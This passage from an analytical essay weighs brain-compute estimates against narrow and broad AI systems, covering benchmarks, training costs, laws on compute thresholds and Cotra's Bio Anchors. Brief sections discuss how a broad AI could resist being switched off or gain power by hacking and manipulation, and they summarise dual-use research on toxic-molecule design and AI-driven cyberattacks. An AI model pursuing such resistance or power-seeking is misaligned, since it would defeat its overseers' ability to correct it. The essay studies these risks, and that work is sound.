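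The 35 successes in the first experiment were spread unevenly across five targets. According to the Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), 18 were for IL-17A and only one was for TrkA. The other three targets had eight, five and three.

Specialised models seem to have higher success rates. 凤凰网 notes that the original RFdiffusion paper reported 19 percent. The research organisation Biohub reports rates of 36 to 88 percent for small binders that it designed with a specialised model, also for five targets. These results aren't directly comparable, because some proteins are much harder to bind than others, and OpenAI's and Biohub's experiments shared only one target, PD-L1. But nothing in them suggests that GPT-6.2 had overtaken the best specialised models at this task.

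General models did better in computer tests. One test was to design a protein around a specified fragment. OpenAI's newest internal model succeeded in 43.7 percent of cases and RFdiffusion in 27.8 percent, while GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. oaoage reports that GPT-6.2 scored 93 percent at predicting how small molecules fit into proteins, compared with 50 percent for the specialised DiffDock-L. OpenAI's models were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence, and they may have memorised some of the test material during training.

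The first experiment also fits Drexler's model quite well. A general model made the plan and wrote code for the particular problem, and specialised models did part of the work. Writing the code amounts to making a small narrow tool on demand, which is what Drexler wanted the service-developing service to do. But in this experiment a broad model provided that service, and the narrow systems depended on it for the unfamiliar part of the job.

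In another test, general models not built for biology beat specialised ones. The journalist Губайловский reports in *Claude и ChatGPT только начали работать с белками и уже бросили вызов* that in November 2026 Xinming Tu of the company Phylo asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to predict the sequences of little-studied bacterial proteins. New versions of Anthropic's Claude beat both the other language models and the specialised networks, which had been trained on enormous collections of protein sequences (3.15 billion in the case of ESM3).

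The two approaches also overlap. OpenAI made its protein model GPT-4b micro by training a smaller version of a general model on proteins and information about their evolution and function. GPT-Rosalind, its 2026 model for the life sciences, scored 0.751 on a test of biological data analysis, according to an unsigned online summary of the announcement. Two general models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.732 and 0.550, so the choice of general model made far more difference than specialisation did.

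In mathematics, general models caught up with specialised ones within a year. In 2024 two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. In 2025 a version of Gemini, a general model, solved five of that year's six problems after some extra training in mathematics. It worked in ordinary English, so nobody had to translate the problems, and it finished within the contest's four and a half hours. The problems differed between the two years, so the scores are not an exact comparison.

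The gap is widest on puzzles designed to be unfamiliar. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 Astra far outscored the small specialised network that Glass and colleagues built. Narrow systems are weakest on tasks for which nobody has prepared a service, which is also where the services model has the least support.

### Models that use only part of themselves

A model can also contain something like a collection of specialists. In a mixture-of-experts model, parts of the network consist of many smaller networks called experts. A component called a router activates only a few of them for each token. Drexler describes a 2017 translation model with thousands of experts. Such designs could increase the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation.

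Drexler took this as evidence that broad systems naturally divide work among specialised parts. Nobody assigned the experts their specialties, but during training they came to handle different features of grammar and meaning. He also compared the router with the brain, which activates some regions more than others depending on the task.

But these experts aren't narrow systems in the sense premise 3 needs. They learn together from the same objective, and their outputs need further processing by the rest of the network. An expert that handles certain kinds of phrase can't translate or do chemistry by itself. The design shows that a broad model needn't use all its knowledge at once, but not that developers could build one by joining separately trained systems.

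DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a convenient example because its design and parameters are public. In most of its layers, the router picks eight of 256 experts for each token, and one more expert is always active. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion, or 5.5 percent, for each token.

### The cost of running a broad model

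A language model needs about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, because it multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total. DeepSeek-V3 therefore needs

2 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ = 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

At its release, DeepSeek advertised a speed of 60 tokens a second. Multiplying that by the computation per token gives about 4.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s. This is 1/225 of Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and only about one and a half times Moravec's figure for playing chess as Deep Blue did.

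The result depends on the estimate of the brain's computation. Carlsmith's estimates for the synapses range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. DeepSeek-V3 uses nearly half as much computation as a brain at the low end of that range, and less than a twenty-thousandth as much at the high end.

DeepSeek-V3 has broad abilities but is far from the strongest model of 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their leading models, so nobody outside those companies can do the same calculation for them. At 60 tokens a second, such a model would need about 8 trillion active parameters, 225 times as many as DeepSeek-V3, to reach 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

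So a system doesn't have to be narrow to run on less computation than a brain. The objection's second premise was about narrow tasks, but it also seems to hold for a wide range of written work. That removes one reason to assemble general ability from small parts. We can't conclude from this how much computation it would take to do everything a brain does, since a language model isn't controlling a body or watching a room while it writes.

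### The cost of training it

Broad models need large amounts of compute mainly for training. For comparison, a brain that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total, the same amount needed to train a thousand of the translation systems in the earlier example.

A model needs about six FLOP per active parameter for each token it learns from: two to make a prediction, and about four to work out how to change the parameters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the cost was roughly

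6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Other developers have used much more computation. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI, estimates that training took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. The table converts these figures to brain lifetimes, using two estimates of the brain's computing power.

| Model | Training cost (FLOP) | Lifetimes at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Lifetimes at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
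|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | 20 | 0.2 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 500 | 5 |

All three models took more computation to train than a person's brain performs in 32 years by Carlsmith's central figure, but only Grok 4 did by the higher figure. By either figure, DeepSeek-V3's computation relative to the brain's is much lower for running than for training.

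The reason is that models of this kind make up for doing less computation per word by training on far more words. At the rate Cannell assumed, a person would take in 5 billion words in 10⁹ seconds. DeepSeek-V3 trained on about 3,000 times as many tokens but used only about 2.2 × 10¹¹ FLOP on each. The brain would have performed 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per word, or 900 times as many. Dividing 3,000 by 900 gives the factor of 3.3 in the table.

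However, a lifetime of brain computation is not an obvious target for training. A newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution produced, while a model usually starts with random parameters. People also learn from sight, touch and action, and much of the brain's computation doesn't involve words. Developers may also be using more computation than they need.

If a system with broad ability needs less computation to run than a brain, but more to train than a brain performs in a lifetime, then the first such system will arrive when a developer can afford the training. That developer will already have enough hardware to run many copies. A cluster like xAI's Colossus, with a peak speed of 10²⁰ FLOP/s, would take 58 days to perform 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training at full speed, and several times as long in practice. If the finished model needed as much computation to run as DeepSeek-V3, the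 cluster could run about 2 million copies at once, even at a tenth of its peak speed.

The services model has a similar pattern, since a developer can also copy a narrow service freely. But a developer of narrow services can train them one at a time and start earning money from the first, while a developer of a broad model has to pay for one very large training run before having anything to sell. The broad model's developer can then spread that cost over many kinds of work.

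### Long reasoning, many copies and memory

These figures are for the computation needed to run one stream of text. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which increases the computation per answer but not per second. Total computation per task is therefore a better comparison. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in one minute. DeepSeek-V3 could produce about 800,000 tokens with that much computation, which would take 3 hours and 45 minutes at 60 tokens a second.

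Such a model can still use more computation than a person on the same problem. If it made 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, it would use about as much as a brain does in 12 minutes. The rule of two FLOP per parameter also leaves out the computation needed to refer back to earlier tokens, which grows with the length of the text and can exceed the rest of the model's computation in very long texts. A long task could therefore take several times as much computation as the rule suggests.

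Running copies in parallel also changes the comparison. About 225 copies of DeepSeek-V3, each producing 60 tokens a second, would together use 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If a brain uses that much, a team of 1,000 copies would use as much as four or five brains, still far less than 1,000 people. Whether an AI system runs on less computation than a brain therefore depends on whether the system is one copy or the whole team.

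Memory is a more serious limit. Stored at one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 takes up 671 gigabytes, so it needs at least nine H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. One H100 roughly matches Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. The nine chips together therefore have about nine times that much, but generating a single stream of text uses only about 1/2,000 of it.

The chips also have to read the parameters from memory. An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes a second. At that speed, reading 37 billion one-byte parameters for every token limits the chip to about 90 tokens a second, though its arithmetic units could process 13,500. Companies get around this by serving many users at once, so the chip reads a parameter once and uses it for several tokens. This makes broad models cheap for a company with millions of customers but relatively expensive for somebody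 running a single copy at home.

Narrow systems still have an advantage in memory. A phone could hold many copies of the Tiny Recursive Model, which has 7 million parameters. Each service in a collection can also sit on a different machine and load only when someone needs it. A mixture-of-experts model has to keep all its experts available, because it may need different ones for the next token.

### Why "human-level" has no exact price

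Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue against treating broad ability as one thing that a system either has or lacks, as the comparison has done so far. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. A system is more general if it can achieve a wider range of goals in a wider range of environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no correct way to list or weight them, so any single score for general intelligence depends on somebody's choice of weights.

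The choice of weights can determine which system scores higher overall. Suppose system A scores 90 on scientific reasoning and 30 on handling objects, while system B scores 60 on both. If the two tasks count equally, both systems average 60. If scientific reasoning counts for 60 percent, A averages 66 and B still averages 60. If it counts for 40 percent, A's average falls to 54 and B scores higher.

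Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think people make a poor standard. Humans learn language easily but are bad at abstract logic, have little working memory and can't calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. Observers also tend to change the standard, as they did when computers mastered chess. A high score on an IQ test may go along with other abilities in people, but it may not in a machine with a different design. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain "strange", with superhuman abilities in some areas and surprising failures in others. Neither an odd mistake on an easy task nor a brilliant result on one test is enough to show whether a system has general intelligence.

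If there is no single quantity called general ability, no exact amount of computation can correspond to a human level of it. Tasks differ enormously in how much computation they need. Champion-level chess needs very little, and nobody knows how much it would take to do everything a plumber does. The computation needed for "human-level" AI therefore depends on which tasks are included and how well a system has to do them.

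The argument has limits. A system that outperformed people at every task would be ahead however the tasks were weighted, though Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a system is unlikely while machines and brains differ in design. And a forecaster who is already uncertain by several orders of magnitude may not need an exact figure for computing power, provided that the disputed tasks don't require vastly more of it than the others.

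Narrow systems can cover any fixed list of tasks almost by definition, because developers could in principle build a system for each one. The services model, which combines many narrow systems, should therefore be compared with a single general model on tasks that aren't on the list, where the broad models of 2026 have done better.

A forecaster can still ask what resources a system needs to complete a particular list of tasks to a particular standard. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6 percent at about 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent at about 75 minutes. Even for one test, the resources needed depend on the required success rate and the model's year.

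## Whether AI needs human breadth to be powerful or dangerous

The second claim in the objection's third premise is that a system that fails at most unfamiliar tasks could still change the world if it does one important task well enough. To test it fairly, we need definitions of power and danger that don't already include breadth.

### Judging AI by its effects

An AI system is powerful if it, or people using it, can make large changes to the world. It is dangerous if it makes serious harm much more likely or much worse. Both depend on more than the system itself, because the same program can do more damage when its user is skilled or its target is poorly defended.

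Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI by its effects because, as a funder, it wanted to know how many people a development might affect and how deeply. Karnofsky therefore set aside questions that don't bear on this, such as whether machines could be conscious. He also wanted the term to cover systems that outperform people in only a few areas, because their benefits and risks might differ from those of superintelligence and still deserve attention.

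The definition also affects the forecast. Karnofsky thought there were many possible paths to transformative AI, some of which didn't require machines to replicate most of what brains do. Transformative AI is more likely to arrive by at least one of several paths than by any particular one. If three independent paths each had a 10 percent chance of success within 20 years, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 percent. A forecaster who considers only human-like AI leaves out some of the paths and will tend to expect a longer wait.

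Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, under which AI is transformative if it meets any of three conditions:

- It can do everything human scientists would need to do to develop a technology that brings about a transition on this scale.
- It can do, without help and at about the cost of employing people, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned more than half of all wages.
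- It is itself the main cause of such a transition, for example as surveillance technology or autonomous weapons.

Only the condition about jobs requires breadth across the whole economy, but all three are very hard to meet. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Luke Muehlhauser explained that most people who came across the term underestimated how large a change it refers to. He charted six measures of human well-being and power, and the industrial revolution changed them far more than the Black Death or the two world wars did. AI could therefore cause a catastrophe without being transformative, so evidence that a narrow system is dangerous doesn't show that it could transform the world.

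One drawback of defining AI by its effects is that nobody can observe them until they happen. A forecaster also has to identify abilities that could produce those effects. These might be a single narrow ability with high stakes, the few abilities needed to speed up AI research, or enough abilities to replace human workers generally.

### One ability with high stakes

The best-known demonstration that a narrow system can be dangerous comes from drug design. Researchers use generative models to propose drug candidates, and normally set the models to give toxic molecules low scores. Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, described how researchers reversed this scoring so that the model favored toxic molecules. The project began as a thought experiment, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed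 to create new biochemical weapons* (2022).

The model proposed tens of thousands of candidates in less than six hours, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a later review. They included known chemical weapons and new molecules with even higher predicted toxicity. The researchers made none of them, so nobody knows whether the predictions were right. But the demonstration showed that someone could very easily redirect a useful model towards harm.

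Specialised biology models raise similar concerns. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that people could misuse a model designed to produce flu antibodies by using it to strengthen a virus. Researchers have used models trained on DNA to help create new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and some worry that similar methods could work for small viruses that infect people. *Without safeguards, AI-Biology integration risks accelerating future pandemics* (Wang, Huot and colleagues, 2026) adds that connecting protein models to laboratory experiments can make the cycle of designing and testing much faster.

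A specialised model's abilities depend heavily on its training data. Evo 2, for example, was trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all kinds of living things. Its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect human cells, and according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, this made the model worse at predictions about human viruses. Developers can therefore limit a specialised model by leaving out dangerous data, but someone else who has that data might be able to restore the ability.

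In *From capability uplift to capability governance*, Luhachack, Connell and Berger (2026) don't think Evo 2's abilities alone mean that such models can design dangerous new pathogens. They cite a 2025 report by the US National Academies, which concluded that AI helps most with ideas and design, while testing the results in a laboratory remains a major bottleneck. They think the most important change may come from connecting several systems, such as a biology model, an AI agent that plans the work and an automated laboratory. Such a combination would be a small version of Drexler's services model.

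Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether general models could help beginners with the laboratory work. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks that model the steps for producing a virus. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

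The participants could use the leading models of the time, without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests. At the start, they could choose from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI models including o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5 and others in the GPT-4 family. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the last few weeks.

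Four people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people (6.6 percent) without them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27 percent and 12 percent. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because video shows manual technique better than text.

The models may still have helped a little. So few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. In growing cells, one of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of those without, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that language models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with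 a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times.

The trial tested general models, which newer ones have all since overtaken, and it doesn't show how much a specialised biology model would help an expert. But it helps to explain why a single ability may have limited effects. A design for a toxic molecule or a virus can't hurt anyone until someone uses it to make the real thing, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill. A narrow system is therefore most dangerous when its users already have the other resources and skills they need.

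Cyberattacks require much less physical work from an AI system. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, explains that attackers were using software in which AI agents operate hacking tools. Security teams had designed this software to test their own defences. Attackers combined it with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to other models.

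The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run in large numbers. An agent might find a forgotten key in minutes that could once have gone unnoticed for years. But the agents exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their attacks were easy to detect. The NCSC thought good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

This is good evidence that AI can do harm without matching people at everything. It is weaker evidence about narrow systems, because a cheap model can still be general. The agents have to write commands, interpret the results and change course when something fails, and developers now usually get those abilities from general language models. In December, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) cited progress in frontier models, the most capable general models, as the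 reason for organisations to reconsider their risks.

### Automating AI research

A single ability could also have large effects by leading to others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses people in all intellectual activities. Good argued that such a machine could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". But his argument depends on only one of those activities, designing machines. A machine that was excellent at designing AI but very bad at law or gardening could start the same process.

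AI research is also easier to automate than many other jobs. Researchers do most of it on computers, they can often measure whether an idea worked, and AI companies know the job well because they already do it. When research produces a better training method, the company can use it for its next model and then run many copies of that model as researchers. Automating a job like plumbing with robots would save labour but wouldn't help anyone build better robots.

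Whether this process speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling in the quality of AI software takes 12 months, and each later doubling takes 20 percent less time because the AI researchers have improved. The next two would take 9.6 and 7.7 months, and the total time for any number of doublings could never exceed

12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months.

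In practice, something else, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, would have to stop the process before then. But if new ideas became harder to find so quickly that each doubling took 10 percent longer than the last, progress would slow even if machines did all the research.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures one of the abilities this process would need. It divides AI research into implementation (writing code and running experiments) and "research taste" (choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions). Other tests already covered implementation, so *TasteVal* measures how well a model designs and interprets experiments on an assigned problem.

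Each run works as follows.

1. The model being tested acts as the Researcher. It receives one of eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model or making a model more resistant to malicious prompts.
2. It describes an experiment to the Coder, an AI agent that is the same in every run. The Researcher can't run experiments itself, so better coding gives it little advantage.
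3. The Coder carries out the experiment on one H100 chip and reports the results.
4. The Researcher designs another experiment, and the process continues until it has used 40 hours of computing time or 120 hours have passed.

For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two attempted each task, using the same Coder and the same limits, and the best human attempt became the standard for that task. The main measure is

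compute multiplier = (computing time the expert needed) / (computing time the model needed),

where both times are for reaching the same score. If an expert reaches a score in 40 hours and a model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. By this measure, twice as much taste is worth as much to a laboratory as chips that run its experiments twice as fast.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested 20 models, with six runs per task. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reached 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, while the experts' cost $9,123, mostly for their salaries. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

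That trend may exaggerate how quickly the models are improving. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final scores regardless of how long each Researcher took to reach them, the leading models' results relative to the experts' doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The newest models reach an expert's level much sooner than earlier models did, but the quality of their best work is rising more slowly.

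The tasks were also easier than much real research. Every task came with a quick and reliable way to score results, and none needed more than one chip. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of the earlier model Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be due to chance. The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was significant. The best experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored improvements smaller than that variation, while one leading model, Fable 5.1, rarely repeated an experiment.

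Jaffe and Sherburn sampled 540 of the models' final submissions and found none that relied on a truly new component. Most used existing methods or combined them. But the experts didn't invent a new component either. Of their submissions, 20 percent tuned a known method, 72 percent combined known components and 8 percent modified one. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether models can make major discoveries, and it doesn't cover choosing which problems to work on.

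To illustrate the possible stakes, Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into the AI Futures Model, an existing forecast. This raised the estimated chance that improving taste alone could cause runaway progress from 51 to 88 percent, and moved the median date for superhuman AI from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as fast in real AI research as it does on their tasks.

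The ability to do AI research is therefore a plausible threshold for forecasting, and a system could reach it without being able to do most human jobs. The brain's computing power is a poor guide to when that will happen, because research also requires chips for experiments. A TasteVal run uses up to about 1.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP on experiments, and we can't use brain estimates to work out how many such runs a discovery needs.

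However, the models that do well on TasteVal are general language models, and their training on a wide range of text may be part of why they do well. Designing an experiment requires mathematics, programming, knowledge of earlier work and the ability to understand written instructions. Even to automate one profession, a system might need to be much broader than a chess engine like Stockfish.

### Replacing people across the board

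The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the opposing view in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In a passage that Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, he accepts that machines already outperform people in narrow domains and that specialised systems will have many uses. But he thinks some profound issues arise only with machines that have "enough general intelligence to substitute for humans across the board".

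One economic reason to agree is that the work machines can't do limits how much they can speed up a project. Suppose machines can do a fraction *p* of the work instantly and at no cost, while people must still do the rest at their usual speed. The project can then go at most 1 / (1 − *p*) times as fast as before. If machines do half the work, that is twice as fast, and if they do 90 percent, it is ten times as fast. The limit disappears only when machines do everything. As long as some essential tasks need people, those people also keep their wages and some power to refuse. A society in which nobody's work is needed would therefore be very different from one in which machines do 90 percent of the work.

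Breadth matters for planning too. Stockfish plans very well in chess, but a plan to make money or seize power can meet legal, technical and social obstacles. A system that could handle only one kind of obstacle would need a person to deal with the others. Narrow systems also tend to fail when conditions change. The Tiny Recursive Model's score fell to zero when researchers merely removed the puzzle identifiers.

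Breadth may matter most for whether a system can resist correction. A system could stop people from switching it off only if it understood that they could, predicted when they might try and had some way to prevent it. The chess engine Stockfish can't do this, however strong it becomes, because it has no information about anything outside the game. If people misuse a narrow system, others can try to stop them, but a broad system that pursued its own aims might be able to outwit everyone who tried to stop it.

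Simple programs can get out of control. In 1988 a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer and spread much faster than he had intended. It disabled thousands of machines, a large share of the internet at the time. But it couldn't change its methods, so administrators contained it within days by fixing the weaknesses it used. A program that could find new weaknesses as quickly as people fixed the old ones would have been much harder to stop.

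These arguments are strong, but they imply a need for less than the full range of human abilities. Bostrom himself listed six abilities that could give a machine great power: improving its own intelligence, planning strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. The list leaves out abilities such as playing tennis and looking after children. He also thought a machine good enough at improving its own intelligence could use that ability to acquire the others, so AI research would be an important threshold on his view too.

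The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel develop, describes "savant" systems that far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short at others. She warns that anyone who expects AI to become just like us before it becomes superintelligent could be surprised. Karnofsky similarly expected that by the time AI could do most jobs, it would already be far better than people in some areas. Both views suggest that AI would become powerful or dangerous enough to matter before it could replace people at every task.

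So far, though, developers have found that building a broad model is an effective way to get many high-stakes abilities. The same families of general models now write code, design proteins, run experiments and find weaknesses in software. One training process tends to produce both hacking skill and knowledge of chemistry, even though hacking doesn't require chemistry. So the first system with a particular dangerous ability may be broad, even if that ability alone would be enough to do harm.

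### Compute thresholds in law

Governments have had to decide which AI systems deserve attention before seeing their effects, and several have used training compute thresholds to do so. None of the main thresholds is an estimate of the brain's computing power.

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to report to the US government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Congress has passed no law to replace it.

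Two important laws with compute thresholds are in force in December 2026. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 applies to frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and requires their largest developers to publish safety frameworks. The table shows how long a brain would take to do the same amount of computation at Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

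| Rule | Models covered | Threshold (operations) | Time at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, general threshold | Any model | 10²⁶ | 3,200 years | Revoked in 2025 |
| US executive order, biological threshold | Models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²³ | 3 years | Revoked in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | 10²⁵ | 320 years | In force |
| California SB 53 | General-purpose frontier models | 10²⁶ | 3,200 years | In force |

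The revoked order came closest to the objection's view of narrow systems, because it treated a specialised model as potentially important at a thousandth of the compute. Evo 2 shows what difference this makes. Its largest version has 40 billion parameters, so training it on 9 trillion letters of DNA took roughly

6 × 4 × 10¹⁰ × 9 × 10¹² = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

That is about 22 times the order's biological threshold but only about a fiftieth of its general threshold. Evo 2 also falls below the thresholds in both laws now in force, and neither law sets a separate threshold for biology models. Even a larger DNA model might fall outside both laws, because the EU's threshold is for general-purpose models and California's law covers only models designed to produce a wide range of outputs.

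A threshold of 10²³ would still miss some dangerous uses of narrow systems. A V100 chip running at full speed for six hours, about as long as the drug-design model took to propose its toxic molecules, performs only about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. No government could require a report on every computation of that size. A low threshold also doesn't prove that the models above it are dangerous, because officials choose these figures partly out of caution and the order required only reports.

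Compute thresholds can miss broad models too. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which is above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Grok 4 exceeds both. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and falls below both. The NCSC didn't name the open models used in the attacks it saw in 2026, but a model can be broad, cheap and freely available without reaching any threshold now in force.

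## What the benchmark does in a timeline forecast

Forecasters have to give a date, whereas officials can set a compute threshold without knowing when a developer will reach it. The objection's fourth premise, meant to follow from the other three, is that brain equivalence is the wrong threshold for forecasting advanced AI. But forecasters have used estimates of the brain's computing power in several ways, and an argument against one use may not apply to another.

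### Four uses of a brain figure

A forecaster who has a date for brain-equivalent hardware can use it as any of the following.

- A trigger: advanced AI will arrive at about the time the hardware does.
- A floor: advanced AI won't arrive before then.
- A soft ceiling: advanced AI will probably have arrived by then, or by the time somebody can also afford the training.
- The centre of a probability distribution: AI is about as likely to need less computing power than the brain as it is to need more.

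Premises 1 to 3 rule out the benchmark as a floor, because a machine that uses another method may need less computation than a brain. DeepSeek-V3 handles a wide range of written work on about 1/225 of the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith estimated for the brain, and a system that does one dangerous thing well could need far less than that. Training computation doesn't establish a floor either. By the same estimate, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 all took more computation to train than a brain performs in 32 years, but this only describes what developers have done so far, and it isn't true of DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4 if the brain does 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

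The ceiling is still largely valid, and premise 1 supports it, because a machine that can use any method can also use the brain's. Premise 3 lowers the ceiling, since a system might transform the world without doing everything a brain does. The main difficulty is that the hardware date alone allows no time to find the software and pay for the training.

The three premises are reasons to think that less computing power might be enough. They have little bearing on whether AI will arrive with the hardware. The usual reason to doubt that it will is that AI also needs something else, such as training data or a new idea. Someone can accept all three premises and still expect computing power to determine when AI arrives, as Kokotajlo does when he compares brains with birds.

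It is harder to say whether the brain figure belongs at the centre. Grace put it there because a forecaster might have no idea whether engineers design minds better or worse than evolution does. Premises 1 and 2 give some reason to expect a lower requirement, while missing ideas and the computation needed for training give reasons to expect a higher one. Anyone who keeps the brain figure at the centre has to argue that these roughly cancel out.

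### From a brain to a training run

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made the most detailed attempt to turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date for transformative AI (TAI). TAI here means software that could raise the growth of the world economy from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent. Forecasters usually call her model Bio Anchors. A biological anchor is an estimate of the computation AI needs, based on a quantity in biology.

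Moravec compared the brain with the computer that would run the finished system, whereas Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train it. For three of her anchors, she assumed the system would be a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

1. She started with Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.
2. She raised it to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a machine, because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be somewhat less efficient than the brain.
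3. She estimated the network's size. Networks typically perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and she thought a network working at human speed would do this 0.1 to 10 times a second. At 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, it would have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centred her estimate on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in the brain.
4. She estimated how many training examples a network of that size needs. In her model, the number grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters, roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.8.
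5. She multiplied by the length of each example, measured in seconds of the system's own experience.

Written as a formula, this is

training cost = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^0.8,

where *F* is the FLOP per second of experience, *H* is the number of seconds per example, *P* is the number of parameters and *K* is a constant that Cotra estimated from evidence on earlier networks. The last two terms together give the number of examples. Yudkowsky, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, quotes a figure of about 10¹³ for a network of this size. If each example takes 100 seconds, the cost is

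10¹⁶ × 100 × 10¹³ = 10³¹ FLOP.

Cotra calls *H* the effective horizon length, which is roughly how long a system has to act before it can learn how well it did. The horizon is one word for a network that predicts the next word, but it might be years for a network learning to run a company. Cotra thought networks with short horizons could do a lot of useful work, such as answering customers' calls or writing routine code. But a transformative system might also have to pick up unfamiliar skills quickly, and animals evolved that ability over generations that lasted years. Training a machine to learn that quickly might take examples that last months or years.

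Ajeya Cotra thought an effective horizon length of anywhere from one second to several years was plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. Varying it across that range moves her median estimate of training compute from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP, even though the brain figure stays the same.

### Six anchors

The three network anchors differ only in their horizons, which are short, medium or long. Cotra added three others.

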